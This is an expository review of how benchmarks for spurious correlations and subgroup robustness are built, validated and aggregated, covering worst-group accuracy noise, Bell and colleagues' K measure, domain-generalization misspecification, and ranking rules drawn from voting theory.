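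Some methods did better with less accurate group labels. On the symmetric smiling task, GroupDRO's WGA was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with inferred ones, although only 20% of the images assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable selection. Because they used one base network per dataset, we can't separate that effect from other kinds of luck, so gaps of a few points in their table mean little.

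### Better estimates for small groups

Evaluators can also reduce the noise by using data from all groups to estimate performance on each one. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to do this in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They start by pooling the variance. If a model classifies all three images in a group correctly, the variance estimated from that group alone is zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Pooling instead estimates a single σ² from all groups and assumes that the estimate for group a, with n_a examples, has variance σ²/n_a.

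Empirical Bayes then pulls each group's measured accuracy Z_a toward the overall mean μ:

$$\hat\mu_a = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_a}\,(Z_a - \mu)$$

τ² is the variance of true accuracy between groups, also estimated from the data. Suppose the mean is 80%, τ is 10 points and a group scores 33.3%. The estimate for that group is 60% if it has 12 images and 45% if it has 49. In the example of 360 identical groups, a good estimate of τ² would be close to zero, so every group's estimate would be about 75% and no group would falsely appear much worse than the rest. The version of the James-Stein estimator that Herlihy and colleagues tested is similar, but it shrinks all groups by the same proportion.

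Their own method, structured regression, predicts a group's accuracy from its attributes and other facts about its members. A separate term for each group lets the estimate depart from the general pattern, but a penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support them. For NICO++, such a model could estimate the accuracy on dogs in dim light partly from the accuracy on other dogs and other dim images.

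Herlihy and colleagues tested the estimators on hospital records, using samples of 5,000 patients divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. All three estimators were much more accurate than separate group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in those small groups, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones while still containing the true value about as often as they should. Mussard and colleagues averaged the three worst groups when choosing settings, which is a cruder way to reduce noise in the score.

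These tests did not use spurious-correlation benchmarks, where borrowing data from other groups is riskier. A model that relies on the background may do well on most waterbirds and on most birds photographed on land, yet fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Estimates that borrow from the other groups will understate that failure unless the group has enough images to outweigh the borrowed data.

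## Tests of whether the benchmarks measure the right thing

Even without noise, WGA could measure something other than resistance to a spurious correlation, such as accuracy on rare classes. Two benchmarks might then rank methods differently because they test different things. Bell and colleagues investigated this possibility in 2024.

Bell and colleagues correlated the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues across methods for each pair of datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Neither Waterbirds nor NICO++ is saturated, since methods average 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement within WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts.

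DFR is responsible for a good part of the negative correlation. It scores 2.03 standard deviations above the mean on Waterbirds and 2.43 below it on NICO++, where balancing 360 groups leaves it little data. With 19 methods, its contribution to Pearson's r is

$$\frac{2.03 \times (-2.43)}{19 - 1} \approx -0.27$$

The order of most other methods on NICO++ is probably noise, so the negative sign is weak evidence that the two benchmarks reward opposite qualities.

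### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should have three properties:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Their measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. Their measure is the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
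- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with benchmarks that test similar things, and agree less with those that don't.

How well a benchmark distinguishes between methods can depend on the amount of training data as well as the task. Zhou and colleagues found that, on a version of ColoredMNIST, a reference model that saw only gray digits led ERM by 13 points with 500 training examples but by only 3 with 2,000.

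Convergent validity, an idea from psychological testing, means that two tests of the same trait should give similar results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 AI benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a concept and checks whether model rankings agree more within a concept than between concepts. The benchmarks that Bell and colleagues studied all supposedly test the same concept, so they needed to quantify how much each one tests it.

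### How K works

A spurious correlation should make a task harder if the attribute often accompanies the label, the model learns the attribute easily, and the intended feature is hard to learn. Mutual information reflects only the first of these conditions. For example, a network that sees only grayscale images cannot exploit the colors in ColoredMNIST, but the mutual information between color and label is the same for it as for any other network.

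Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models. M_ERM is an ordinary model, and M_RW is the same network trained with group reweighting, which penalizes use of the spurious link. The likelihood of the worst test group's labels under a model is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers. K is the log of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})} = \sum_{i \in \text{WG}} \left[\ln p_{\text{RW}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

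Dividing the sum by the number of examples gives ERM's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted model's. The published values are almost certainly averages, because a total of 1.32 over the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set would mean the models barely differ. As an average, 1.32 means reweighting multiplies the probability of the correct label by e^1.32 ≈ 3.7, for example from 20% to 75%. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference, and a negative K means it makes the correct labels in the worst group less likely.

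K depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. In a two-class task, a model is wrong whether it gives the correct label a probability of 40% or 1%, but its loss is ln 40 ≈ 3.7 higher at 1%. An overconfident ERM model can therefore raise K without making any more mistakes.

### Checks with noise and new datasets

Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets to check that K responds as intended. K rose on Waterbirds and CelebA as they strengthened the link between attribute and label. Adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered K because it made the shortcut less useful, and plain gray backgrounds had the same effect. Adding noise to the birds raised K because it made the intended feature harder to learn. Neither kind of noise affects mutual information.

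They also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural scenes, and has the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses the continent where a photograph was taken, Asia or Europe, as the attribute. A linear classifier on pretrained features did no better than chance at identifying the continent, so the attribute offers no practical shortcut. K is only 0.22 for this dataset, although the two datasets have the same mutual information because their group sizes are equal. This is good evidence that K measures more than how often attribute and label coincide.

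### Results for eleven benchmarks

To score each benchmark's convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K between the two. The score is how much the correlation falls per unit of difference. Waterbirds scores 0.41, so its correlation with a benchmark whose K differs by 1 should be about 0.41 lower than with one whose K is the same.

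| Benchmark | K | ERM's spread over groups | Spread over methods | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | CBLoss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | ReWeight |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | GroupDRO |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
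| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | GroupDRO |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | ReSample |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | GroupDRO |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – | Focal |

(Spreads are standard deviations in points of accuracy.)

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. They stress that they are not criticizing MultiNLI itself, whose creators did not design it to test spurious correlations. Animals vs. Plants passes the other two tests even though it has no usable shortcut, so differences between groups and between methods can evidently arise for reasons other than a shortcut.

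K has a similar weakness. CheXpert's K is slightly higher than Waterbirds', although its normalized mutual information is below 0.001, compared with 0.67 for Waterbirds. Class imbalance is a likely explanation, because about 90% of CheXpert's patients belong to one class and balancing the groups also balances the classes. If the X-rays held no information, ERM would give the rare class a probability of 0.1 and a balanced model would give it 0.5, so K for a group in the rare class would be ln 5 ≈ 1.6 even with no spurious correlation. The low K of Animals vs. Plants, where 23% of images are in the smaller class, suggests that moderate imbalance adds little to K when the classes are easy to tell apart. In CheXpert, the imbalance is greater and the task is harder.

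The verdict on ImageNetBG may also have a simpler explanation. SubpopBench has no background labels for this dataset, so it uses the nine classes as groups. ReWeight and ERM have identical scores on it in the label-free results, which suggests that the classes are the same size and the weights are therefore equal. In that case, K compares two models trained the same way and would be about zero however much they relied on the background.

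MultiNLI's convergent validity score must rely on differences in K between text and image models, because CivilComments is the only other text benchmark and a slope needs more than one comparison. This is a problem because Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images, and they warn that K is not comparable between the two.

Each of these slopes also comes from at most ten comparisons, and one of the comparisons for Waterbirds is with Citybirds, a near-copy of it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* takes two precautions that would help here. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models, because related models tend to have related scores, and it cuts the larger benchmark in each pair to the size of the smaller. SubpopBench's methods include several close variants of reweighting, so they provide fewer independent comparisons than there are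 methods.

### Does choosing by K work?

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that won there. They compared this with two simpler strategies, using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) or over the valid ones (ReSample). They also tried all three strategies on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from different regions of the world. The table gives the WGA of each strategy's method.

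| Test dataset | Average of all benchmarks | Average of valid benchmarks | Closest benchmark | Method from closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CBLoss |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | ReWeight |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | LISA |
| ColoredMNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | LISA |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | LISA |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | ReSample |
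| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | ReWeight |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | Focal |
| Mean of these eight | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |
| CivilComments | 72.53 | 72.50 | – | – |

(CivilComments has no closest benchmark because MultiNLI, the only other text dataset, failed the validity test.)

The closest benchmark gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. Averaging over valid benchmarks beat averaging over all of them on six of nine. A sign test shows how often chance would produce such a count. If each strategy were equally likely to win on each dataset, the probability of at least six wins in nine would be

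$$P(X \ge 6) = \frac{84 + 36 + 9 + 1}{2^9} = \frac{130}{512} \approx 0.25$$

A two-sided test would need eight wins out of nine for significance at the 5% level. If each of the three strategies had a one-in-three chance of coming first, the closest-benchmark strategy would have at least five successes in eight with a probability of about 0.09, even with the tie counted as a success. Compared directly with the valid average, that strategy has five wins, two losses and a tie, a one-sided probability of 0.23.

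These tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is by treating the datasets as independent trials. Comparing the two averages always means comparing ReSample with GroupDRO, so a significant result would mainly show that one of these methods beats the other.

Most of the margins are small compared with the variation between seeds. The closest-benchmark strategy is within one point of the all-benchmark average on half of the datasets. Only MetaShift has a gap above the 4.5 points needed for significance with three runs and a standard deviation of 2 points. There, the closest-benchmark strategy scores 7.7 points below the valid average, a difference of five of the 65 photographs in the smallest test group. The 2.2-point gain on NICO++ could come from a single run. MetaShift is also why the strategy has a lower mean than the valid average despite winning more often.

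Bell and colleagues say only that choosing the closest benchmark "may improve performance", which is a fair reading of these results. They also found four methods that do well across benchmarks: CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO all had a high median WGA and varied little from one benchmark to another. Choosing one of these methods is easier than matching a benchmark on K, and the choice does not depend on any one dataset.

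### Circularity and the need for group labels

K is high when reweighting improves accuracy on the worst group, so it partly defines a benchmark's difficulty by how well one of the competing methods does on it. If a shortcut ruins accuracy on the worst group, but the minority is so small that a reweighted network memorizes it, K would be close to zero and the benchmark would seem to have no serious spurious correlation. Using K to choose benchmarks could therefore favor reweighting and related methods, which include three of the four methods that Bell and colleagues found most reliable.

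They respond to the circularity objection with a second version of K that uses GroupDRO instead of reweighting. Across all the benchmarks and altered datasets, the two versions correlate at 0.97. K also changed little with other learning rates and batch sizes, with correlations above 0.9. These checks show that the exact weighting rule does not matter much, but they don't remove the circularity, because GroupDRO also weights groups differently and uses the same group labels. A more independent reference would be a network trained on images without the shortcut, such as the birds on gray backgrounds that Kirichenko and colleagues used.

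K also requires accurate group labels. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the attribute labels at random, K became less able to detect the spurious correlation. They acknowledge that all their tests, as implemented, need known groups, so the tests can't assess a benchmark whose shortcut is unlabeled. The need for labels limits K's practical value, because anyone who can calculate it has a labeled dataset and has already trained two models on it, and could instead compare several debiasing methods directly on that dataset.

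A benchmark can pass the tests and still be unacceptable for other reasons. CelebA has the highest K of the eleven, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking because its binary gender labels record an annotator's impression and could reinforce harmful views.

### Shortcuts that still work at test time

A benchmark can also fail if the spurious feature remains useful in the test data. This criticism comes from research on domain generalization, where models train on some domains, such as a few hospitals, and are tested on another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best specialized methods on all of them.

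Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM often wins because the test data don't penalize reliance on spurious features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance. Its precursor, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the spurious link must reverse between training and test, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

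A small invented example shows what "far enough" means. Labels are +1 or −1. The core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature is s times the label plus independent noise of the same size, with s = 1 in training. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of w has an accuracy of

$$\text{Acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + ws}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right)$$

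where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best model for the training data has w = 1, and a model that ignores the spurious feature has w = 0.

| Weight on spurious feature | Training data (s = 1) | Test, link slightly weaker (s = 0.8) | Test, link absent (s = 0) | Test, link reversed (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
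| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the link weakens slightly, the model that relies most on the spurious feature still performs best. It beats the core-only model whenever (1 + s)/√2 > 1, or s > 0.41, so the link can lose more than half its strength before relying on it becomes worse than ignoring it. A benchmark with s = 0.8 would therefore rank these models in the reverse of their order in a setting where the link disappears.

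*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) found the same reversal in a simulation with linear regression. A model using all features predicted better than one using only the causal feature when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, but worse when that relation changed sign.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a harmful shift. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on similar images but can miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet. A test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung have a tube would not expose this failure.

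### Accuracy on the line

In the table above, accuracy in training and test conditions rises together when s = 0.8, and moves in opposite directions when s = 0 or −1. Researchers call the first pattern accuracy on the line. Its formal definition says that for some slope a and small tolerance ε, every model f satisfies

$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

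where ID (in distribution) means data like the training data and OOD (out of distribution) means data from the new domain. A positive a gives accuracy on the line, and a negative a gives accuracy on the inverse line.

According to Salaudeen and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. They found that most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they audited still showed it, so they consider those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. These include PACS (objects in different artistic styles), VLCS (objects from four photo collections) and Terra Incognita (wildlife from different camera locations).

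ColoredMNIST can meet the condition when its test domain reverses the link between color and label, depending on which domains the model trains on. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three domains, two where color had a positive link to the label and one where the link was strongly negative. The baseline methods did well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding a second domain with a negative link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because training could then include a reversed link.

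*Spawrious* (2023) supports the argument. It used DomainBed's tuning procedure to test methods on AI-generated images of dogs with deliberately misleading backgrounds. ERM came last, 7.3 points behind the best method on average, whereas all methods had scored about the same on DomainBed. Because the tuning procedure was the same, the type of shift is the most likely reason for the difference.

NICO++ may have been built to test something other than spurious correlations. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label changes, from diversity shift, where new domains bring unfamiliar features. *NICO++* (2023) compares nine datasets and reports, as a strength, that NICO++ has the smallest change in how inputs relate to labels and the largest change in the inputs themselves. The low K of NICO++ is consistent with this, and a method's rank there may have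 little to do with spurious correlations.

The criticism applies less to benchmarks that report worst-group accuracy (WGA). When the worst group on Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, every image that counts toward the score has a background associated with the wrong label, so relying on the background always lowers accuracy. Relying on a spurious feature may not lower average accuracy at a new hospital or camera location.

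### Harmful shifts hidden in the average

Some of these test sets do contain harmful shifts, but only in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect to look for them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which test examples each model got right, and searched for the subset of a given size on which OOD accuracy had the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. They chose the subset using one set of models and tested it on another. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

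| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with inverse pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) and some heart-related findings. In Terra Incognita, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras.

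A search for the lowest correlation will find low ones, so the result has to be compared with controls. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect isn't just selecting difficult images. This second control doesn't fully rule out label errors, because better models will be marked wrong more often on mislabeled examples, which also produces a negative correlation. Label errors are unlikely to explain a subset as large as 77%, but they could explain the 6% in PACS.

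### Objections to the misspecification argument

Both the models and the data affect whether accuracy on the line appears. Suppose the core feature in the invented example becomes twice as strong, perhaps because of better pretraining, and a new model uses both features optimally for the training data. ID accuracy rises from 92.1% to 98.7%, and accuracy with a reversed link rises from 50.0% to 91.0%. A collection of models that differ mainly in the quality of their core features will therefore show accuracy on the line even when the shortcut hurts all of them. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported inverse patterns on real data, and Salaudeen and colleagues attribute such findings to a more diverse selection of models. A positive line is thus a reason to suspect a benchmark, but it can't prove that the shift is harmless.

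There are other explanations for ERM's success on DomainBed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's spurious features are subtle and spread over many dimensions, which would make them hard to remove even if they do harm. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) notes that some of the specialized methods' theoretical guarantees require sufficient and diverse training domains, which it considers impractical. If either explanation is right, a benchmark where no method beats ERM may be testing the right thing and showing that the methods fail.

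A harmful shift does not guarantee that a benchmark will distinguish between methods, either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Specialized methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

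Both ways of validating benchmarks are also biased against ERM. Bell and colleagues require ERM to fail, and the misspecification argument favors datasets where the best in-distribution models do badly. A suite chosen this way can be used to compare debiasing methods, but not to estimate how often ERM needs one.

### Measuring the strength of a feature in language models

K combines the frequency of a spurious link with how easily a model learns each feature. Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, isolated ease of learning by making two features coincide perfectly. In one case, all the training passages were either code with Spanish text or prose in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflict, the resulting model classified passages by language.

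If D(A, B) is the average log-odds with which a classifier follows feature A over feature B in such conflicts, a single strength s for each feature predicts it well:

$$D(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works like an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A difference of 4 in strength means odds of about 55 to 1 (e⁴) in favor of the stronger feature. The experiments covered 37 features and 663 pairs. The formula predicted the winner of a left-out pair using strengths estimated from the other pairs. It was right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and 96.5% of the time for linear probes, which read a fixed model's internal activations.

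Language and leetspeak (digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier trained to detect lies could easily learn some other feature of the training examples instead. Feature strengths under fine-tuning and probing had a rank correlation of only 0.63, which supports Bell and colleagues' view that the difficulty of a spurious correlation depends on the model and how it is trained. Fine-tuning strengths were more consistent across language models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

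The gap in strength also helped predict whether extra data could stop the classifier from relying on the shortcut. When training included one of the two missing combinations, labeled by the weaker feature, the classifier learned to handle the other missing combination in 69% of cases. It consistently failed to do so when the gap exceeded about 12.7. In related tests, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the training data. If this also holds for images, "95% correlated" is an incomplete description of a benchmark, because 5% can mean 56 birds or several thousand faces.

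Feature strength has limits as a measure of benchmark difficulty. Measuring it requires labels for both features and examples of every combination. For some pairs, reversing which values went together in training changed which feature the model learned, which a single strength per feature can't explain. When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every passage the same label. The experiments didn't rank debiasing methods, so it is unknown whether two benchmarks with similar gaps in feature strength would favor the same method.

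## How to build a suite that can support a ranking

A claim that one method is best is a prediction about datasets nobody has tried yet. Testing it requires datasets that resemble those, a fair measurement on each, a rule for combining the results, and enough datasets to make luck an unlikely explanation for the ranking.

### Designing the suite

Designers should begin by stating which tasks the ranking covers, for example "image classification with a pretrained network, one known attribute and at least 50 training examples in every group". Zong and colleagues similarly argue that calling an algorithm better for medical imaging in general requires consistent results on several datasets. A precise statement narrows the claim, but it also determines which datasets to leave out. The example above excludes NICO++, because its smallest training group is empty.

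The datasets should then vary in the properties that have changed the order of methods in earlier experiments. Four types of shift, one or several shortcuts, and few or many groups make 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. With only one dataset per combination, an odd result could come from the combination or from a quirk of that dataset, so even a modest design needs two per combination, or 32 datasets. Where no public dataset exists, designers have to build one, as Mussard and colleagues did with Stylized Meta-Album. Designers can use checks such as K to remove datasets without a usable shortcut, but this biases the suite against ERM.

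The remaining steps concern measurement.

| Step | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set a minimum test-group size | A margin of ±2 points at 88% accuracy takes about 1,000 examples in the group | 4,000 test examples for four groups, 360,000 for 360 |
| Keep a separate table for each level of label access | Group labels moved DFR from first to 18th on NICO++ | Up to three times as many training runs |
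| Give every method the same number of tuning trials | Extra trials mean extra chances of a good or lucky setting | Two-stage methods use more compute per trial, so the suite should report that too |
| Repeat the chosen setting with at least five seeds | Some methods vary by several points between runs | Five runs per result instead of one |
| Publish every prediction on every test example | Others can run paired tests, redefine the groups or correct the labels | Little storage, but patient data may need access controls |

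Testing 17 methods on 12 datasets, with 16 tuning trials and five final runs for each pairing, takes 17 × 12 × 21 = 4,284 runs per level of label access. Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models in 6,800 GPU-hours, about one hour per model. At that rate, each level would take roughly half a year on one GPU. Their networks were small, so a suite with larger ones would take longer.

### Three rules, three winners

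The rule for combining the results can decide the winner by itself. In this invented example, three methods have the following WGA on seven datasets.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean score | Mean rank | Head to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 80 | 55 | 76 | 68 | 89 | **71.4** | 2.43 | Loses to B 1–6, to C 3–4 |
| B | 71 | 64 | 81 | 57 | 77 | 70 | 75 | 70.7 | **1.71** | Beats A 6–1, loses to C 3–4 |
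| C | 73 | 65 | 82 | 58 | 74 | 66 | 74 | 70.3 | 1.86 | **Beats A and B 4–3** |

Method A has the best mean score because of dataset 7, much as DFR leads in SubpopBench because of Waterbirds. Method B has the best mean rank because it never comes last. Method C beats each rival on four of the seven datasets, so it wins under head-to-head majority.

Many leaderboards report a mean win rate, which is the share of all comparisons with a rival that a method wins. This is mean rank on another scale. With k methods, no ties and a mean rank of R, the win rate is

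$$\text{win rate} = \frac{k - R}{k - 1}$$

which gives B 64%, C 57% and A 29%.

Mean score suits someone who will face many such tasks and cares equally about every point. Head-to-head majority suits someone who has a single new dataset and wants the method more likely to do better on it. Mean rank is the hardest of the three rules to justify, because a method's mean rank depends on which other methods are in the table.

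### How other entrants change the order

Removing A from the example reverses the order of B and C. C then has a mean rank of 1.43 and B has 1.57, although none of their scores changed. On datasets 5 and 6, A had ranked between B and C, which put B two ranks ahead of C instead of one.

This happens on real leaderboards too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked language models on each of 57 exam subjects by their average rank in accuracy, speed and output length. On world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found similar reversals in 44 of the subjects.

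The choice of methods to compare can also distort a significance test based on mean ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe a researcher who enters a new method along with several weaker versions of it. When the new method beats an older rival, its weaker versions do too, which pushes the rival further down, but when the rival wins, it finishes only one place ahead of the new method. With four weaker versions, each win for the new method counts for five ranks and each loss for one. SubpopBench includes several closely related reweighting methods, which may distort its mean ranks somewhat in the same way.

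### What voting theory says about benchmarks

Social choice theory studies the same problem in elections, with voters in place of datasets and candidates in place of methods. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 concerns four conditions that seem reasonable for any voting rule:

- a method that is better on every dataset ranks higher overall;
- no single dataset always dictates the order;
- the order of two methods depends only on how those two compare on each dataset;
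- the rule gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of results.

With three or more methods, no rule that uses only the order on each dataset can meet all four conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024) adapt the theorem to machine learning in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Mean rank breaks the third condition. Head-to-head majority breaks the fourth because it can rank methods in a circle. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures.

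The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between methods. But averaging counts a point the same on every dataset. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels in a two-class test set changes an accuracy of a to about 0.25 + 0.5a. The methods stay in the same order, but the gaps between them halve, and so does the dataset's influence on the mean.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often adding a new system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from the GLUE language leaderboard, added the rest one at a time and repeated this 50 times. The order changed about eight times per run under the Borda count, which ranks systems by their mean rank. It changed about three times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of rivals it beats head to head minus the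 number it loses to, and never under mean score. The Copeland rule is so a reasonable choice when points are not comparable across benchmarks, although it left more ties.

Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting avoids Arrow's problem and gives a consistent order if the preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the methods can be lined up so that one method does best on each dataset and the others do worse the further they are from it on either side. Debiasing methods might line up by how strongly they rebalance the data, from ERM to group subsampling, with methods near one end doing best when correlations are weak and methods near the other when they are strong. Last-layer retraining has no obvious place in that line, so the condition may well fail.

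A varied suite will probably also have a less stable ranking. Zhang and Hardt studied 18 multi-task benchmarks and found that the more the tasks disagreed about the order of models, the more sensitive the combined ranking was to irrelevant changes. Designers of a suite that deliberately covers different kinds of shift should therefore publish the results for each dataset as prominently as the overall order.

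### How many datasets a ranking needs

The usual check on a table of ranks is the Friedman test, which measures whether mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain if all methods were equally good. For k methods on N datasets, with mean ranks R_j, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the statistic as

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right], \qquad F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi^2_F}{N(k-1) - \chi^2_F}$$

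where F_F is a less conservative version. If the test finds a difference, researchers can use the Nemenyi test to look for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$\text{CD} = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

At the 5% level, q is 2.728 for five methods, 2.949 for seven and about 3.46 for 17.

The results of Idrissi and colleagues, with seven methods on four datasets, make a useful example. The mean ranks are 2.0 for SUBG, RWG and GroupDRO alike, 4.25 for RWY, 5.5 for JTT, 5.75 for ERM and 6.5 for SUBY. This gives χ² = 20.25 and F = 16.2, far above the critical value of about 2.7, so the methods clearly differ. The critical difference is

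$$2.949\sqrt{\frac{7 \times 8}{6 \times 4}} \approx 4.505$$

and the largest gap is 4.5, so the test just fails to separate any pair. The three methods that use group labels in training took the top three places on all four datasets, yet four datasets are too few to establish that any one of them beats ERM. (The formulas are also only approximate for so few datasets.)

For a suite the size of SubpopBench, with 17 methods on 12 datasets, the critical difference is

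$$3.46\sqrt{\frac{17 \times 18}{6 \times 12}} \approx 7.1$$

CRT, the leader by mean rank, is only 5.8 ranks ahead of ERM. Solving the formula for N gives the number of datasets needed to detect a gap of d ranks:

$$N = \frac{q_\alpha^2\,k(k+1)}{6d^2} = \frac{3.46^2 \times 17 \times 18}{6 \times 2^2} \approx 150$$

for a gap of two ranks among 17 methods. With the same tuning trials and seeds as before, that would take about 53,500 runs, or six years on one GPU.

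With five methods on 12 datasets, the critical difference falls to about 1.8, but the ranks also cover a smaller range. The two thresholds are about the same when converted to win rates, since 7.1/16 and 1.8/4 are each roughly 45 percentage points. Leaving out methods helps when they never rank between the two being compared, because the gap between those two then stays the same while the threshold shrinks. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, adding three much stronger methods cut the chance of detecting a real difference between two others from 94% to under 5%.

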